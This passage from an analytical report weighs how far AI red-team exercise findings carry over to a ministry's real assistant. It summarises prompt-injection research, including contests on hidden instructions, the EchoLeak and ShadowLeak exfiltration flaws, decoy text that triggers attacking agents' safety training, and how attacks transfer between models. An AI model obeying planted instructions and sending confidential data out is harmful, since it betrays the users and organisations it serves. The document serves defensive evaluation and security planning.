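The correction can also fail if the organisers record a stand-in for pressure, which works only if it is related to pressure in the same way in the exercise and the office. Suppose they record only whether a task was due within the hour. In the exercise, 75% of sessions have such a deadline. Of these, 90% are pressured, compared with 50% of the rest, so secrets appear in 11% of sessions with a short deadline and 7% of the others. In the office, 20% of sessions have a short deadline, but most of these involve trivial tasks, such as confirming a hotel. Reweighting by deadline gives 0.20 × 11% + 0.80 × 7% = 7.8%, more than three times the correct 2.5%. Pearl and Bareinboim's version of this problem uses language skill as a stand-in for age, when skill at a given age differs between two cities.

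The assistant may also change how people work. If managers set tighter deadlines because staff have an assistant, and the share of pressured sessions rises from 5% to 20%, the expected rate becomes 4%. The ministry should use workload figures from after staff began using the assistant.

### An order of portability

Few findings from an exercise are rates, and many need no calculation. The table ranks six kinds of finding by how likely each is to hold in the ministry's own office without further testing. The ranking assumes that the organisers copied the ministry's assistant carefully and that neither the players nor the model behaved differently because they realised it was a test.

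| Finding | Example | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in permissions or data access | The assistant's account can open the personnel folder | System, date |
| Gap in procedure or logging | The log omits the retrieved passages, and nobody has the provider's night number | System, people on duty, date |
| Ranking of two designs | Fewer leaks when an official approves each email | People, system, attacker, setting and outcome, closely enough to keep the direction |
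| Weakness of one model version | The model follows instructions hidden in small print | System, attacker, date |
| Rate of human error | 30% of officials act on a wrong threshold | People, system, setting, outcome, date |
| Absence of failures | No bids leaked in a week | All six |

A permissions flaw ranks first among these findings because it affects every user at all times. An IT administrator can confirm it in a minute by using the assistant's real account to open a folder it should not have access to. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes a similar flaw in a live service. Rein Security reported that a retailer's assistant screened messages in its main chat more strictly than text typed into the search field. Rein did not name the retailer, so outsiders cannot check the claim, but the retailer easily could.

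Findings about gaps in procedure hold slightly less well in real deployments because people find ways around the gaps. For example, an official who happens to know one of the provider's engineers may reach her at midnight even though the contact list has no number.

A ranking, like the comparisons in the nuclear wargames, can hold in settings where the rates behind it do not. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes a defence that the company Tracebit tested in an imitation company network. Tracebit planted text in decoy passwords that was meant to trigger the safety training of an attacker's AI agent. Across five models and 152 runs, agents completed at least one attack path in 91% of runs without the text and 15% with it. The text reduced attacks by all five models, but by different amounts. Claude Opus 4.8 took over the whole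 account in 93% of runs without the text and never with it, while Kimi K2.6 was the least affected.

This ranking might not hold for models whose safety training has been removed. The planted text works by triggering that training, so it may have no effect on them. Tracebit, which sells decoys, has not tested such models, and an attacker who has read about the defence would have good reason to use one.

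Measuring a different outcome can reverse a ranking. In Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026), researchers used two automated tools to attack the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions on attacks that were not in the training data. The version trained on the larger collection did worse, with up to 19 of 40 tasks hijacked, compared with 11 of 40 for the other version. The test was small, but the pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the first tool mostly reworded a few tricks. Likewise, a red team that gets 300 tenders past the ministry's assistant may have found fewer weaknesses than one that gets 40 past it.

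In one test from the same article, a filter that threw out every suspicious document blocked most attacks, but the agent it protected completed only 16% of its users' real tasks. If the ministry ranked designs by leaks alone, it might choose an assistant that completes too few tasks to be useful.

A weakness found in one model version holds for as long as the ministry runs that version with the same instructions, which may not be long. *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that seven of the 53 agent projects surveyed by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, issued updates at least daily. *Knowledge Decays* (Munger, 2019) argues that when the things researchers study change quickly, the age of a result becomes a large source of error. The paper is about social science and the internet, but its argument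 applies at least as strongly to AI services. An after-action report that takes three months to write may describe a version of the assistant that is no longer in use.

The model's weakness ranks above human error here because that finding doesn't depend on an exact rate. "The model follows hidden instructions" is still true if the rate falls from 40% to 20%, but "30% of officials act on a wrong threshold" is false if the real figure is 15%. The organisers can also replay their saved tenders on the current model in an afternoon, whereas they can't fairly retest an official who has already been caught once. One could argue for the opposite order, since people change more slowly than software.

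An absence of failures comes last because a difference in any of the six conditions could lead to failures in a real deployment. A skilled attacker could probably get the bids if a clumsy red team did, but the clumsy team's failure tells us little about whether a skilled attacker would fail too. The exception is an absence with a known cause. If no bids left because the mail server blocks mail to all outside addresses, the finding is about permissions and carries over to any office whose mail server has the same rule.

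### When the order reverses

The strongest counterexample concerns other organisations. The tax authority has its own access list, separate from the ministry's, but the two may well rent the same model. For the tax authority, the model's weakness could therefore be the most useful finding in the report, and the ministry's open personnel folder the least useful.

Some weaknesses also extend well beyond one model version. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be properly mitigated, according to Help Net Security. If the centre is right, the finding that assistants sometimes follow hidden instructions will still be true years later, unlike a finding about errors in a ministry's phone list, which the ministry can correct in a morning.

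The general weakness found in an exercise carries over to real deployments, but the particular attack and its success rate may not. The ministry already knew that its assistant might follow hidden instructions, and it ran the exercise to learn which ones and how often. For its own decisions, it should still put findings about permissions ahead of shared weaknesses, but an agency that advises many organisations should put shared weaknesses first and treat permissions as examples of what to look for.

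### Whether weaknesses carry over between models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, and over 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

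The researchers then selected 4,700 attacks and ran them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. Most models broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 tries. Attacks that worked on robust models tended to work on less robust ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Robustness had little to do with how capable a model was, so the ministry cannot assume that a more capable version will be safer.

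The success rates are harder to use because a reader looking for one to apply to a ministry could choose from several. The counts imply that 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the paper gives an average success rate of 12.7%, probably because it counts sessions, which can contain several attempts. The average was 27.1% for attacks hidden in outside material, like the ministry's tender, and 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

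A later contest tested only hidden instructions (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

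The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others to test whether attacks that broke one model also worked on others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

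If a ministry has to use a substitute model on an isolated range, and the substitute is much weaker than the ministry's own model, most of the attacks the red team finds may be irrelevant to the office. Attacks found on a robust model are more likely to work on other models. But 44 attacks is a small number, and participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

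Attacks also failed quite often when the researchers reran them on the same model. The right baseline for measuring transfer to another model is therefore the success rate on reruns, not 100%. If an attack works 60% of the time when rerun on the exercise's model and 45% of the time on the ministry's, it is three-quarters as effective on the ministry's model.

The models ranked in mostly the same order in the contest and the reruns. The one large exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had by far the highest rate in the contest but a lower rate on the rerun attacks (45%) than Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). Rates also varied with the kind of task. In the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% when it operated a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 8.9% when it called tools directly. A comparison from one setting may therefore mislead a ministry that uses the model in another.

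Newer versions can be much more robust. The same attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro only 16% of the time. However, developers train on attacks like these. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company Reflection trained its Beam model partly on prompt-injection tasks from Gray Swan, which ran both contests. A new model that resists last year's attacks may have learned to recognise them without becoming much harder to fool with new ones.

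The retraining experiment that Help Net Security describes partly supports this worry. The researchers' best defence let through less than 0.5% of ready-made attacks in a public test. When attackers could rewrite their text about 250 times, they succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. Those 40 were known weak spots, so some of the difference comes from the harder test. Still, after each update the ministry should replay the old tenders and also have a person try new wording.

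Public scores can help the ministry decide when to retest. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks, including one for hidden instructions. The company says it funds the public tests itself and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest, which it needs because it also does private work for AI developers. A worse score for a new version would be a good reason to repeat the ministry's tests, but a better score would provide no evidence about the ministry's permissions.

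Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what a single attack would achieve, not a measure of how often real attacks occur. Their attackers could see the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for. A real supplier who wanted the competing bids would have to guess what the official had asked and which tools the assistant had.

### Evidence from live services

The most direct way to check whether an attack route exists outside a range is to look at flaws that researchers have disclosed in real assistants. The best known is EchoLeak, which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant much like the ministry's. The subtitle of *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world "zero-click" attack of this kind, meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists four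 parts of the attack: an email from an attacker, an assistant with access to the organisation's documents, a model that followed instructions in the text it retrieved, and a way to send data out. The poisoned tender needs the same four parts to work.

EchoLeak therefore shows that the route in the example is realistic, but not how often attackers use it. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers. Severity scores don't measure how often a flaw is used, and they can differ for the same flaw. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, and the United States' National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

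A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and send them to the attacker's web address. The agent sent the request from the provider's computers, so the user's organisation might have had no record of it. If a blue team spots a leak within ten minutes because the leaked data passes through the exercise's mail server, that result will not hold for a service that sends data from the provider's computers.

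Incident reports show what attackers do, but they are poor evidence of how often they do it. The 2025 edition of OWASP's review of agent security listed plausible threats, according to Help Net Security, while the 2026 edition lists known flaws and reported breaches for nearly every category. This is a real change in the evidence, but 28 of the 53 projects in the survey are coding agents, so it may be weak evidence about assistants in ministries. The number of published warnings per project is also a misleading measure of risk. The workflow tool n8n had 57 and the coding agent Roo-Code had 11, but n8n is not necessarily five times as risky, because more people may have examined it.

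A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, gets a company's real, current service tested. A report can confirm that a weakness found in the exercise also exists there. A lack of reports means little unless the company knows how many people looked and for how long. Bug bounty rules also tend to forbid deceiving staff, so these programmes are better for checking findings about software than about people.

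Real attacks can also guide the choice of tests. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, describe how Google DeepMind did this for attackers who use AI. They examined over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware. They then used records of past attacks and expert judgement to look for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, skill or money from attackers. Finally, they picked 50 challenges to test whether an AI model could reduce those requirements. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11. The method is still current, although that score is out of date.

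The ministry could apply the same reasoning to its tender. If an attacker needs one day to write the hidden line and 19 days to find a way past the mail filter, an AI tool that writes the line instantly saves only 5% of the work. A tool that halves the time spent on the filter saves nearly half. An exercise finding about the filter would matter much more to the real risk than an equally striking finding about the writing. The method has the same gaps as all records of real attacks.

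None of these sources tests a prediction from an exercise. EchoLeak, for example, came from security research, not from a follow-up to an exercise. To test a prediction, the ministry would have to write down what the exercise implies for the office, then measure the same thing in a field trial with its own staff. With the officials' agreement, a program could count how many of 1,000 ordinary sessions contain text from a confidential document, without storing the text. The earlier reweighting gives a rate of 2.5%, so the ministry should expect about 25 such sessions, and between 15 and 35 would be unsurprising. If it found 60, pressured sessions would have to make up 40% of office work if the exercise's rates held. If the ministry then confirmed that the true share was close to 5%, it would know that at least one of the exercise's two rates does not hold in the office.
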